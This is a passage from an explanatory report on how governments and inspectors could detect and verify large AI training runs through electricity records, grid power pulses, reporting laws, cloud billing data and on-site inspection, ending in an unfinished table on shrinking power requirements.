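Ordinary meter readings are most useful for ruling out a suspected training run. The 30-megawatt site in the opening example would use about 50 gigawatt-hours over its 90-day run. A site that used a tenth of that could not have done the same work with the same chips. But a site running a chatbot or mining bitcoin could also use 50 gigawatt-hours, so the total alone can't confirm that training took place. Meter readings can also show the day a site began operating, whereas satellite images only narrow the date to the period between two pictures.

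### The pulse of a training run

More frequent power measurements can reveal the alternation between computing and communication during training. In synchronised training, each chip works on its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before any of them starts the next step. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power recordings from a large training job on H100 servers. The chips drew close to maximum power while computing and close to idle power while communicating. Because thousands of chips do this at the same time, the whole site's power demand rises and falls with them.

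Most of the power fluctuation in the recordings was at frequencies between one cycle every five seconds and three cycles a second. Choukse and colleagues say the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) explains how such figures arise. An H100's power falls from 700 watts to about 100, and losses in the power supply raise the 600-watt difference to 667 watts at the grid connection. If 100,000 chips did this at exactly the same time, the site's demand would swing by 66.7 megawatts. By the same arithmetic, the example's 16,000 chips would cause a swing of about 11 megawatts, roughly a third of the site's peak demand. Real chips are slightly out of sync. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) found that peaks on different chips and racks in a cluster of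 that scale were milliseconds apart, which would blur a one-second cycle but not hide it.

A regular pulse of this kind would be good evidence that a site was training one large model. Bitcoin miners have no reason to pause together, and in an ordinary cloud data centre the fluctuations from many unrelated jobs partly cancel out. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points out that fluctuations would also partly cancel if the chips of one large campus were spread over hundreds of sites with independent work.

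However, detecting the pulse requires fast instruments. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare planned and actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and a one-second pulse disappears in a 15-minute average. Grid control rooms receive readings from substations about once a second, but these can properly capture only cycles longer than two seconds, so they would miss much of the frequency range in the recordings.

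Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose using the one-second readings to detect a training job that spans several sites. Their method subtracts the slow trend at each substation and measures how closely the remaining fluctuations move together over a 30-second window. If *N* substations fluctuate by equal amounts and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, the resulting synchronisation index is:

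*SI = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N*

With three substations, the index is 0.33 if they fluctuate independently, 0.8 if their correlation is 0.7, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. An alarm goes off when the index stays high for long enough, and the same calculation shows which substations contribute most. On a simulated grid with three AI data centres, the method distinguished synchronised periods from normal ones much better than chance.

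The method might not do as well on a real grid. Chaudhary and colleagues assume that communication causes a spike in demand lasting 10 to 30 seconds, whereas Choukse and colleagues recorded a drop, often in much faster cycles. The method relies on correlation, so the direction of the change doesn't affect it, but episodes shorter than 10 seconds are harder for it to detect. The operator also has to know in advance which substations supply data centres, so the method is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to starting a search.

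Little public data exists to settle the matter. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) says that measurements from the newest data centres are not public, and builds a statistical model instead. But it cites grid disturbance reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle a second, so grid engineers have apparently seen something like the pulse in practice.

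### Why operators smooth the pulse

Grid operators want to eliminate the pulse in power demand from training. Power stations can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to Nvidia, and repeated swings can make equipment resonate. Choukse and colleagues describe a January 2019 incident in which a faulty power station in Florida, whose output swung by about 200 megawatts, caused oscillations on the grid that stopped only when the unit went offline. Demand from a large training job could swing by more than that. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a customer's demand can change, how much it can fluctuate over short periods, and how much of the fluctuation can fall at frequencies that would make generators or long power lines oscillate.

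Data-centre operators have several ways to comply. Choukse and colleagues built software that runs dummy calculations on the chips during the pauses, which slowed the training job by less than 5%. Nvidia's GB200, which contains Blackwell chips, has a built-in minimum power setting. In a simulation based on the recorded job, setting the minimum at 90% of full power increased energy use by 10.5%. Energy storage in the racks wastes less energy because it charges during the pauses and discharges while the chips compute, but it costs more to install. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a prototype storage system that turned a near-instant 80% drop in a rack's power into a gradual change lasting tens of seconds.

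Smoothing a data centre's power use can already remove most of the evidence of training from it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* reports that always-on software eliminated the training pulses of a region-scale cluster while slowing the work by less than 3%. The pulses are largest at the biggest sites, but utilities have the most reason to insist on smoothing there, and satellites can find those sites anyway. Measuring power closer to the chips would avoid the smoothing effect of energy storage in the racks, but not that of dummy calculations on the chips. Scher and Thiergart think it is likely to be difficult to identify what chips are doing from their power use if a state is trying to deceive the inspector.

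### Who can see the records

Four kinds of records could help find a data centre or estimate its electricity use. In the United States, some go to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics.

| Record | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter data | Utility and customer; regulators can request them | Network operator, supplier and customer | State-owned grid companies, and the government through them |
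| Requests to connect to the grid | Utility or grid operator; often only totals are public | Network operator; publication varies by country | Grid companies and planning authorities |
| Generator permits | Local and state authorities; often online | National authorities; public registers cover all but small generators | Local authorities; publication varies |
| Fuel supply | Supplier and customer; power plants also report to the EIA | Supplier, network operator and customer | Mostly state-owned energy companies |

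Meter data are the most informative and the hardest for outsiders to get. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* reports that private contracts with local utilities often hide the energy use of large crypto-mining sites, although US federal law lets the EIA demand information from any company engaged in "major energy consumption". A foreign government has no such power, so it can get data that the authorities don't publish only through an agreement or spying.

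Requests to connect to the grid can reveal a project years before it opens, but they far exceed what will be built. By late July 2026, large customers had requested 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). About 90% of that was for data centres. It is about 28 times the IT power of all 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database.

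The governor of Texas paused approvals for large new data centres while the grid operator, ERCOT, surveyed 247 projects with requests for at least 75 megawatts and 214 with requests for between 25 and 75. The questionnaire has more than 250 questions, including some about ownership. Answers to those would help an investigator link a site to an AI developer, but ERCOT keeps individual answers confidential and may publish only totals.

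### Reporting duties in December 2026

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation already require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use and other figures to a European database every year. That is enough power for only about 340 H100s, so the threshold covers any serious training cluster. However, the public sees only aggregate figures, and data centres used solely for defence or civil protection are exempt. The scheme measures efficiency and does not record whether the chips are training a model. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act goes further than the EU minimum, according to devtake's *US government is about to make data centers show their power bills*.

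The United States has no federal equivalent in force. The EIA's existing surveys of utilities divide customers into broad groups such as residential, commercial and industrial (Grist, *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*), so data centres don't appear separately. In March 2026 the EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It asked each company about at least one data centre, so the responses would not give a complete list even if every company replied.

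On 27 November the EIA proposed a mandatory annual survey, Form EIA-872, for data centres designed for 1 megawatt or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at about 1,400. The survey would start in 2027, and the public can comment until 26 January, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). One megawatt can run about 500 H100s, which could perform around 3×10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If everyone replied accurately, the survey would cover even sites far too small for a frontier run.

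商傳媒 also reports that Congress passed an act on 1 December that would require the EIA to add computing sites to its existing utility survey, Form 861. Federal energy regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has proposed rules for data centres of the same size. These measures are meant to prevent blackouts, and a 50-megawatt threshold would not cover the site in the opening example.

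China's Energy Conservation Law has long required organisations that use more than 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year to report their energy use. For a site that uses only electricity, this threshold equals a continuous load of about 9 megawatts. The reports go to Chinese officials, so they are more useful to Beijing for monitoring Chinese companies than to outsiders.

Researchers don't have site-by-site electricity records that they could use to find data centres, so they have to estimate electricity use from the buildings. A Harvard-led study published in November 2026 mapped 403 large American data centres and estimated that they used 82 terawatt-hours a year, with a range of 68 to 99 depending on how heavily they ran, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study*. Grist notes that the 142 sites in Virginia accounted for about 15% of the state's electricity sales, whereas the state's largest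 utility estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity it sold there. The percentages have different denominators, but the gap still suggests that the researchers missed a lot of the electricity data centres use.

### How the EIA counted cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mining is a useful test of whether a government can find computing sites through their electricity use. Miners run warehouses full of specialised computers around the clock, and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) had both expertise and a legal right to ask for data. The EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mining sites in the United States. It found the maximum power demand of 101 of them, which totalled 10,275 megawatts, an average of about 100 megawatts per site.

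But the EIA found the sites through trade publications, financial reports, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress, rather than by searching meter data. It then tried to match the sites with its records of power plants, and succeeded for only some. The count is therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of what electricity data can reveal.

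Even so, the EIA had no power figure for 36 of the 137 sites, and it had both a location and a capacity for only 52. It explained that mines range from single workstations to huge data centres, often move in search of cheap electricity, and are hard to pick out among millions of customers. The 10,275 megawatts was also the most the sites could draw, not a measurement of what they actually drew. Assuming they ran at 80% of that level, the EIA estimated that they used about 70 terawatt-hours a year.

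As a check, the EIA made a second estimate from a University of Cambridge index of worldwide bitcoin mining. This gave between 25 and 91 terawatt-hours for the United States. The first estimate falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that this provides little support for it. The second estimate also relied on the US share of world mining in January 2022, two years earlier.

The EIA could clearly see cryptocurrency mining in electricity data from five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Their combined output rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. However, the EIA needed news articles and company reports to know which plants to examine.

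To get better figures, the EIA planned a compulsory monthly survey of cryptocurrency miners from February to July 2024. It abandoned the survey on 1 March after mining companies challenged it in court, and agreed to destroy the data it had collected, according to *Federal Government Still Does Not Know How Much Electricity Crypto Mining Uses*. More than two years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of mines as an option for Congress. The EIA's new data-centre survey may be more successful because the agency is taking public comments first instead of using emergency powers, but it will ask for similarly sensitive information.

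### What else draws steady power

Even complete meter data would leave an inspector with many sites to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the number of data centres of different sizes with the number of other customers that draw steady power. The data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Continuous load | H100s it could run | Data centres above this size worldwide | Other customers with similar loads |
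|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | About 5,000 | 335–1,325 | Smelters, chip plants, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses |
| 1 MW | About 500 | No direct estimate | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 kW | About 50 | 10,000–30,000 | Mid-size businesses, of which the United States has millions |

Pilz and Heim had only 70% confidence in their range for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts, and thought it was probably too low because their data lacked many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves. The range is also out of date. The Harvard-led study alone found 403 large sites in the United States, with an average size of 40 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres exceed 1 megawatt, but the lower limit should be 335, because there could be that few above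 10 megawatts.

Searching for AI data centres by their electricity use is manageable at 10 megawatts. Utilities know their customers' names, and an inspector can rule out a hospital or an aluminium smelter with a map and a phone call. A small team could check the thousand or so sites in months rather than years. At 100 kilowatts, there are too many ordinary businesses to check one by one, and the load alone doesn't distinguish them from a room full of AI chips.

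After the easy exclusions, the remaining electricity users are mostly other computing. According to ESIG, a group that studies how power systems work together, data centres and cryptocurrency mines connect to the grid through power electronics, unlike the motor-driven machinery in older factories. These electronics can change a site's demand within seconds and make many sites cut demand at once after a fault. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that on 22 July 2026, after a fault on a power line, data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power and removed about 3,000 megawatts of demand from the grid. The change was visible across the grid of the eastern United States and Canada.

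Grid operators could perhaps use such events to tell computing sites from factories, but not to tell AI from other computing, because ordinary cloud data centres have the same kind of backup equipment. To tell those apart, an inspector needs access to the building or evidence from outside the electricity records, such as chip deliveries.

### Power generated on site

Grid records cover only the electricity a site draws from the grid. In March 2026, seven technology companies promised the US government that they would "build, bring, or buy" the generation their data centres need, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. A data centre that generates part of its power on site will appear smaller in the utility's records than it is, and one that generates all of it may not appear at all. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a weakness of power monitoring for sites of every size. The Harvard-led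 study has the same gap because it excludes on-site power plants.

Generating power on site leaves other evidence, though. The equipment gives off heat and may need an air-pollution permit, and aerial photographs can reveal turbines missing from the permits, as they did at xAI's first Colossus data centre. A 30-megawatt site running at full power also burns almost 200,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, if its turbines convert 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity. That much gas normally comes through a pipeline with its own meter, from a supplier that bills for it.

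## From a located data centre to a particular training run

Permits, satellite images and electricity records can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much computing it could do, but not who is using it or for what. At Colossus 2, for example, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 1% of the site's capacity, and the building and its monthly electricity use would look much the same with or without the run.

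### A change of tenant

xAI formerly trained its Grok models at Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis data centres. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2. Satellite photographs of Colossus 1 would not show this change of user.

Published accounts differ on whether Anthropic trains models at Colossus 1. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes an agreement covering roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips for both training and inference. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses the site for inference because it mixes three generations of hardware. In synchronised training, the faster chips would sit idle at every step until the slower ones finished. This matters less for inference when each group of chips handles separate requests.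 The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic uses the site only for inference.

This was one of the year's most publicised computing deals, and most tenancies attract less attention. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Tenancies can also be short. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), either side can end the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice after early 2027, so a site could change tenants in the time it takes to train one model.

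Ownership records are more useful for estimating some laboratories' computing capacity than others'. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's capacity at 615,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 551,000 to 700,000. Most of that capacity was in two well-studied data centres. Its interval for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides the chips it owns between the laboratory, cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems.

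### How laboratories divide their compute

The best public figures come from press reports, company disclosures and the documents that companies file before selling shares.

| Developer | Period | Division of compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion on research and development (R&D), of which 9.6% went to final training runs |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Roughly half R&D, half inference |
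| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million on R&D, of which 12.3% went to final runs |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million on R&D, of which 22.6% went to final runs |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | At most 27% on serving customers; at least 66% on training, research and internal use |

The figures for final runs, which produce the released models, come from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest of the R&D money pays for experiments, unreleased models and generating artificial training data. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, also have low shares even though they are much smaller. But three companies are a small sample, and one model, MiniMax's video generator Hailuo, accounts for much of the difference between them. Without it, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

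These are shares of spending, and final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher. Denain and Wu point out that chips spend more time idle during experiments, which fail, restart and wait for someone to fix them. Suppose a final run takes 10% of the spending and achieves 35% utilisation, while everything else achieves 15%. The final run would then account for about 21% of the FLOP.

The most recent figures come from Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware calculated the percentages from the company's total compute bill of $8.95 billion. In the first half of 2025, serving customers had taken up to 44%. The category of "training, research and internal use" also includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude, which is inference. The company says it runs its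 compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic may therefore have no data centre used only for training.

A final training run can be small compared with the data centres in Epoch AI's database, as a rough calculation for OpenAI shows. The company had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half served R&D, and a tenth of that half went to final runs, as in 2024, then final runs used about 87,000 on average, or 6% of Colossus 2's capacity.

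### Telling training from inference

Unlike inference, training changes a model's weights. Someone with access to a chip's memory could in principle watch for these changes, and Scher and Thiergart think a working method might take up to three years to develop. They are more sceptical about identifying training by its number format, since developers also train large models using eight-bit numbers.

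A site's network is another clue to whether it is used for training. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that training requires chips to work closely together, whereas inference can run as many separate copies, preferably near users. A site whose chips all share a very fast network is therefore suitable for training, but its owner can still use it for inference, such as running a chatbot.

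Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a data centre could be generating text most of the time while training a frontier model. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy" and assume it achieves lower utilisation than earlier stages.

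### Estimating one model's training compute

Outsiders can also start from the model rather than the building. If the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text, the usual approximation is:

*C = 6 × weights × tokens*

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, the chips perform two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust that weight. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6×10^25 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for those the calculation should count only the weights in use.

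If the developer discloses chip-hours instead, the estimate is chip-hours × 3,600 × top speed × utilisation. For example, if the developer of the same model reported 30 million H100-hours with sixteen-bit numbers, the estimate at 35% utilisation would be 3.7×10^25 FLOP, close to the first result. It is useful to have both sets of figures because a developer who understated one would have to understate the other to match.

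When the developer discloses neither, analysts try to identify the cluster that trained the model and the length of the run, then apply the first formula from the opening section. The calculation depends on knowing that the whole cluster was used for one model. The uncertainty can be large. For Hailuo 02, Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent between $5 million and $51 million on training compute.

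The last resort is to estimate compute from test scores, the method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch AI's own check. It can mislead because developers can find better techniques through experiments and improve a model without a larger final run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Training on a rival's answers can also raise a model's scores without a larger final run. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

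No closed frontier model of 2026 (one whose developer keeps the weights private) appears to have a well-supported public estimate of its training compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that it had limited data on such models beyond early 2025, and the largest run on its public list is still Grok 4, from July 2025. Public information about models has therefore got worse, even though information about data centres has improved. Outsiders can follow the construction of the largest data centres from month to month, but they can't check whether a particular new model has crossed a compute threshold unless its developer reports it.

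### What developers have to report

Two laws now impose duties on developers that carry out large training runs, and a third set of rules did so for fifteen months. All three start from the developer's own reports.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation that covers training compute, training time and energy use, and supply it on request. The Commission publishes a list of these models but not their documentation. The Act's total includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as for the main run, so it can exceed an outsider's estimate of that run alone.

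With H100s and the assumptions of the opening example, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 1,600 chips and 3 megawatts. A satellite search would probably miss a site that small, but a reporting duty still covers such runs. Inconsistencies could expose a false report. If a developer declared 5×10^24 FLOP on H100s but recorded 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, the Commission could ask why it had used enough energy for a run twenty times as large. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer who falsified all the figures consistently would be harder to catch without records from its cloud company or electricity supplier.

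California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report about each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the office. The law does not require developers to state the training compute. A developer that wrongly treated its model as below the threshold would publish nothing, and the state would need other evidence to notice. Its best source might be an employee, since SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers or violations. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

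The American order, Executive Order 14110, came closest to linking information about models to information about data centres. From October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, it directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The department could therefore have compared a developer's report with that of the company whose chips it rented.

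That comparison would have been incomplete, because the order covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s in eight-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could complete a 10^26-operation run in 90 days without its owner having to report the cluster. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not completed it when the order ended, and the order created no inspectors.

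### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company already has much of the information such a regulator would want, because it bills customers by the number and type of chips and the hours of use. If a customer rents 16,000 H100s for 90 days, the company can calculate from the bill that the chips performed at most about 2.5×10^26 FLOP, assuming 100% utilisation. It can't tell from the bill whether the chips performed 10^26 FLOP or whether the customer used them for training.

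*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that providers can roughly classify customers' work from billing data alone. It draws on six interviews with commercial providers, who often collect further technical data about clusters and individual machines to improve their services. These data show how hard the machines are working without revealing the customer's text or model. The customer could also declare the job's purpose in advance, so that the provider could compare the measurements with it.

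Researchers have begun to test finer classification. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses physical measurements that Nvidia chips always make available, so collecting them doesn't slow the customer's work. Its dataset has 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs and 19 that involve no machine learning. Of the training jobs, 59 were deliberately disguised as something else, which makes the test harder than classifying jobs from cooperative customers. The paper contrasts its approach with WAVE, which identifies types of inference with 87–93% accuracy but adds at least twelve times the original running time, too much for any provider to use it routinely.

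False alarms would be a problem here too, but a large provider could reduce them by looking only at customers who rent thousands of chips at once, since there are few such customers and the provider can contact them directly.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists reliable classification that protects customers' privacy as unsolved. It also notes that a customer may divide work among several accounts or providers. Companies do this for ordinary business reasons too. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and others, so no single provider can calculate its total training compute. A regulator could do so only if all of them reported to it in a compatible form. Cloud reports are also less useful for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which own much of their computing capacity. A report from Google's cloud business about Google DeepMind would not be independent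 evidence.

The same executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department proposed the rule in January 2024, but it had not taken effect when the order was revoked a year later.

### What inspectors would add

A government checking a rival's compliance can't rely on the rival's companies to report honestly. The fullest plan for this situation is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review. It covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Developers and chip owners would first declare their clusters and what they had done with them, and inspectors would then check four claims:

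- The developer did the training or inference that it declared.
- The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no undeclared clusters.

Chip registries and satellite images mostly help check the last claim. All four claims need checking, because a state that wanted to break the agreement would do so where the checks were weakest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden cluster, their chance of catching a well-planned violation would be about 40%.

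Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence. Each layer, if fully developed, would address all four claims by itself, and a state could combine several in case one failed.

| Layer | What it would establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | What code and data each chip processed | The chip must resist tampering by its owner |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips match the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
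| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Small jobs fall within the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of false declarations or undeclared work | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts contradict each other or the declaration | Some may lie successfully |
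| National intelligence | Whether informants, intercepted messages or hacked computers reveal a violation | Other states may not trust the evidence |

The first layer includes logs like those in Shavit's scheme. The network taps would record traffic inside the cluster, and the sensors would support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors would repeat parts of the declared work, as Shavit also proposes, then calculate how much computing all of it required and compare that total with the site's measured activity. Unexplained activity beyond that total could indicate an undeclared run.

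The accuracy this requires depends on the size of the site. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the 10^26 run would use 16% of the chips for 90 days, so most of it would still be visible despite an accounting error of 5%. At Colossus 2, the same run would use about 1% of the capacity, and a 5% error could hide several such runs. Sensors are therefore more convincing at a moderately large site than at the largest ones, unless inspectors check the site in smaller sections.

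Confidentiality would be a problem throughout, because the declarations would include model weights, training data and code. Baker and colleagues propose analysing them inside computers that both sides have checked and that would release little more than a verdict on compliance. A related technology, Confidential Computing, is supposed to let a chip run an agreed test without exposing the model or the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. However, Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.

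They are optimistic about the long term and cautious about the present. They could outline a plausible answer to every problem they found, but they expect that a determined state could defeat the chip and sensor layers until much more research is done. The personnel layers need the least preparation. A frontier run involves many people, and one engineer could tell an inspector which model was trained in a building, though a state might be able to frighten that engineer into silence.

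Inspectors would also need a procedure for handling discrepancies, since faulty sensors and poor records can resemble a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the site. If neither step resolved the discrepancy, the inspecting side could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to the cluster.

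## How efficiency gains and spread-out training shrink the footprint

Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about, so the success of inspections depends heavily on how large a site must be to train a model that matters. The largest sites are growing and becoming easier to see, but reaching any fixed level of capability takes fewer chips and less power over time.

### Record sites keep growing

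The record for IT power at one AI data centre has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI puts that record at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 690,000 in March 2026, the latter at the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. The trend is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied their capacities and dates within the likely errors, 90% of the growth estimates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

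By November 2026, the New Carlisle data centre had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to bring its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to 2,263 megawatts in 2028. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would probably become easier to check each year, because outside analysts find the largest sites first.

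Computing capacity at the record site doubles faster than power because chips are getting better. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, each watt supports about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier.

### The power needed for a fixed capability

A government worried about models that could help to build a weapon cares about what a model can do, whatever the size of the run that produced it. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same test results with less training compute. They usually call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data. Together with more efficient chips, it reduces the power needed for a given capability:

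*P(t) = P(0) ÷ (a × h)^t*

*P(0)* is the power needed today and *P(t)* the power needed after *t* years. Each year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of *a* and chip performance per watt rises by a factor of *h*. Run length and utilisation stay the same.

If the compute requirement falls threefold a year and performance per watt rises 1.6-fold, the power requirement falls by a factor of 4.8 each year. A run that needs 100 megawatts today would need 9.5 megawatts in 18 months and 0.9 megawatts in three years. Today that run needs a site of the size that Epoch AI tries to catalogue, but in three years it would draw about as much power as a large hospital.

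Published estimates of *h* are fairly close. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4-fold a year, which doubles efficiency every two years. The twelvefold saving from better hardware over ten years, described in the opening section, equals 1.3-fold a year. Including the eightfold saving from simpler number formats raises this to 1.6-fold. The formats can't keep contributing at that rate, because numbers that already use only eight bits can't be shortened much further.

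### How fast the compute requirement falls

Estimates of *a* differ far more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives one near the low end, about 1.6-fold a year. That figure is for a fixed amount of data and a fixed model size, so it leaves out any gain from choosing them better.

Several estimates put algorithmic progress at around three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), a threefold estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, and a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, at a threefold yearly gain, a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

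Later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, may add to this gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these stages improve efficiency by a further factor of three each year. Multiplying the two gains gives about a ninefold improvement a year.

The highest central estimate is about 60-fold a year, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. For each score on an index of test results, the analysis takes the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line to their compute over time. It then averages the slopes using subjective weights. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thinks 60 is too high but three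 is too low. Estimates based on the first stage of training miss the later stages and distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's answers.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and finds error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The main problem is that few models have both a known training compute and scores on a test that stayed useful for years. Some lines fitted to a handful of models even gave 30,000-fold. The author, Anson Ho, says his best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but that it might change from one day to the next.

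*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found noisy results when it compared models directly at fixed training budgets. Yearly gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

Ho still thinks the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is likely to fall several-fold a year. In one of his examples, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. That suggests a two- to fivefold fall each year.

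The table below repeats the 100-megawatt calculation for each of these estimates. The last column gives the time until the run needs only 10 megawatts. Clymer's image classifier missed data centres smaller than roughly that size.

| Compute needed falls each year | Performance per watt rises each year | Power after 18 months | Power after 3 years | Time to reach 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
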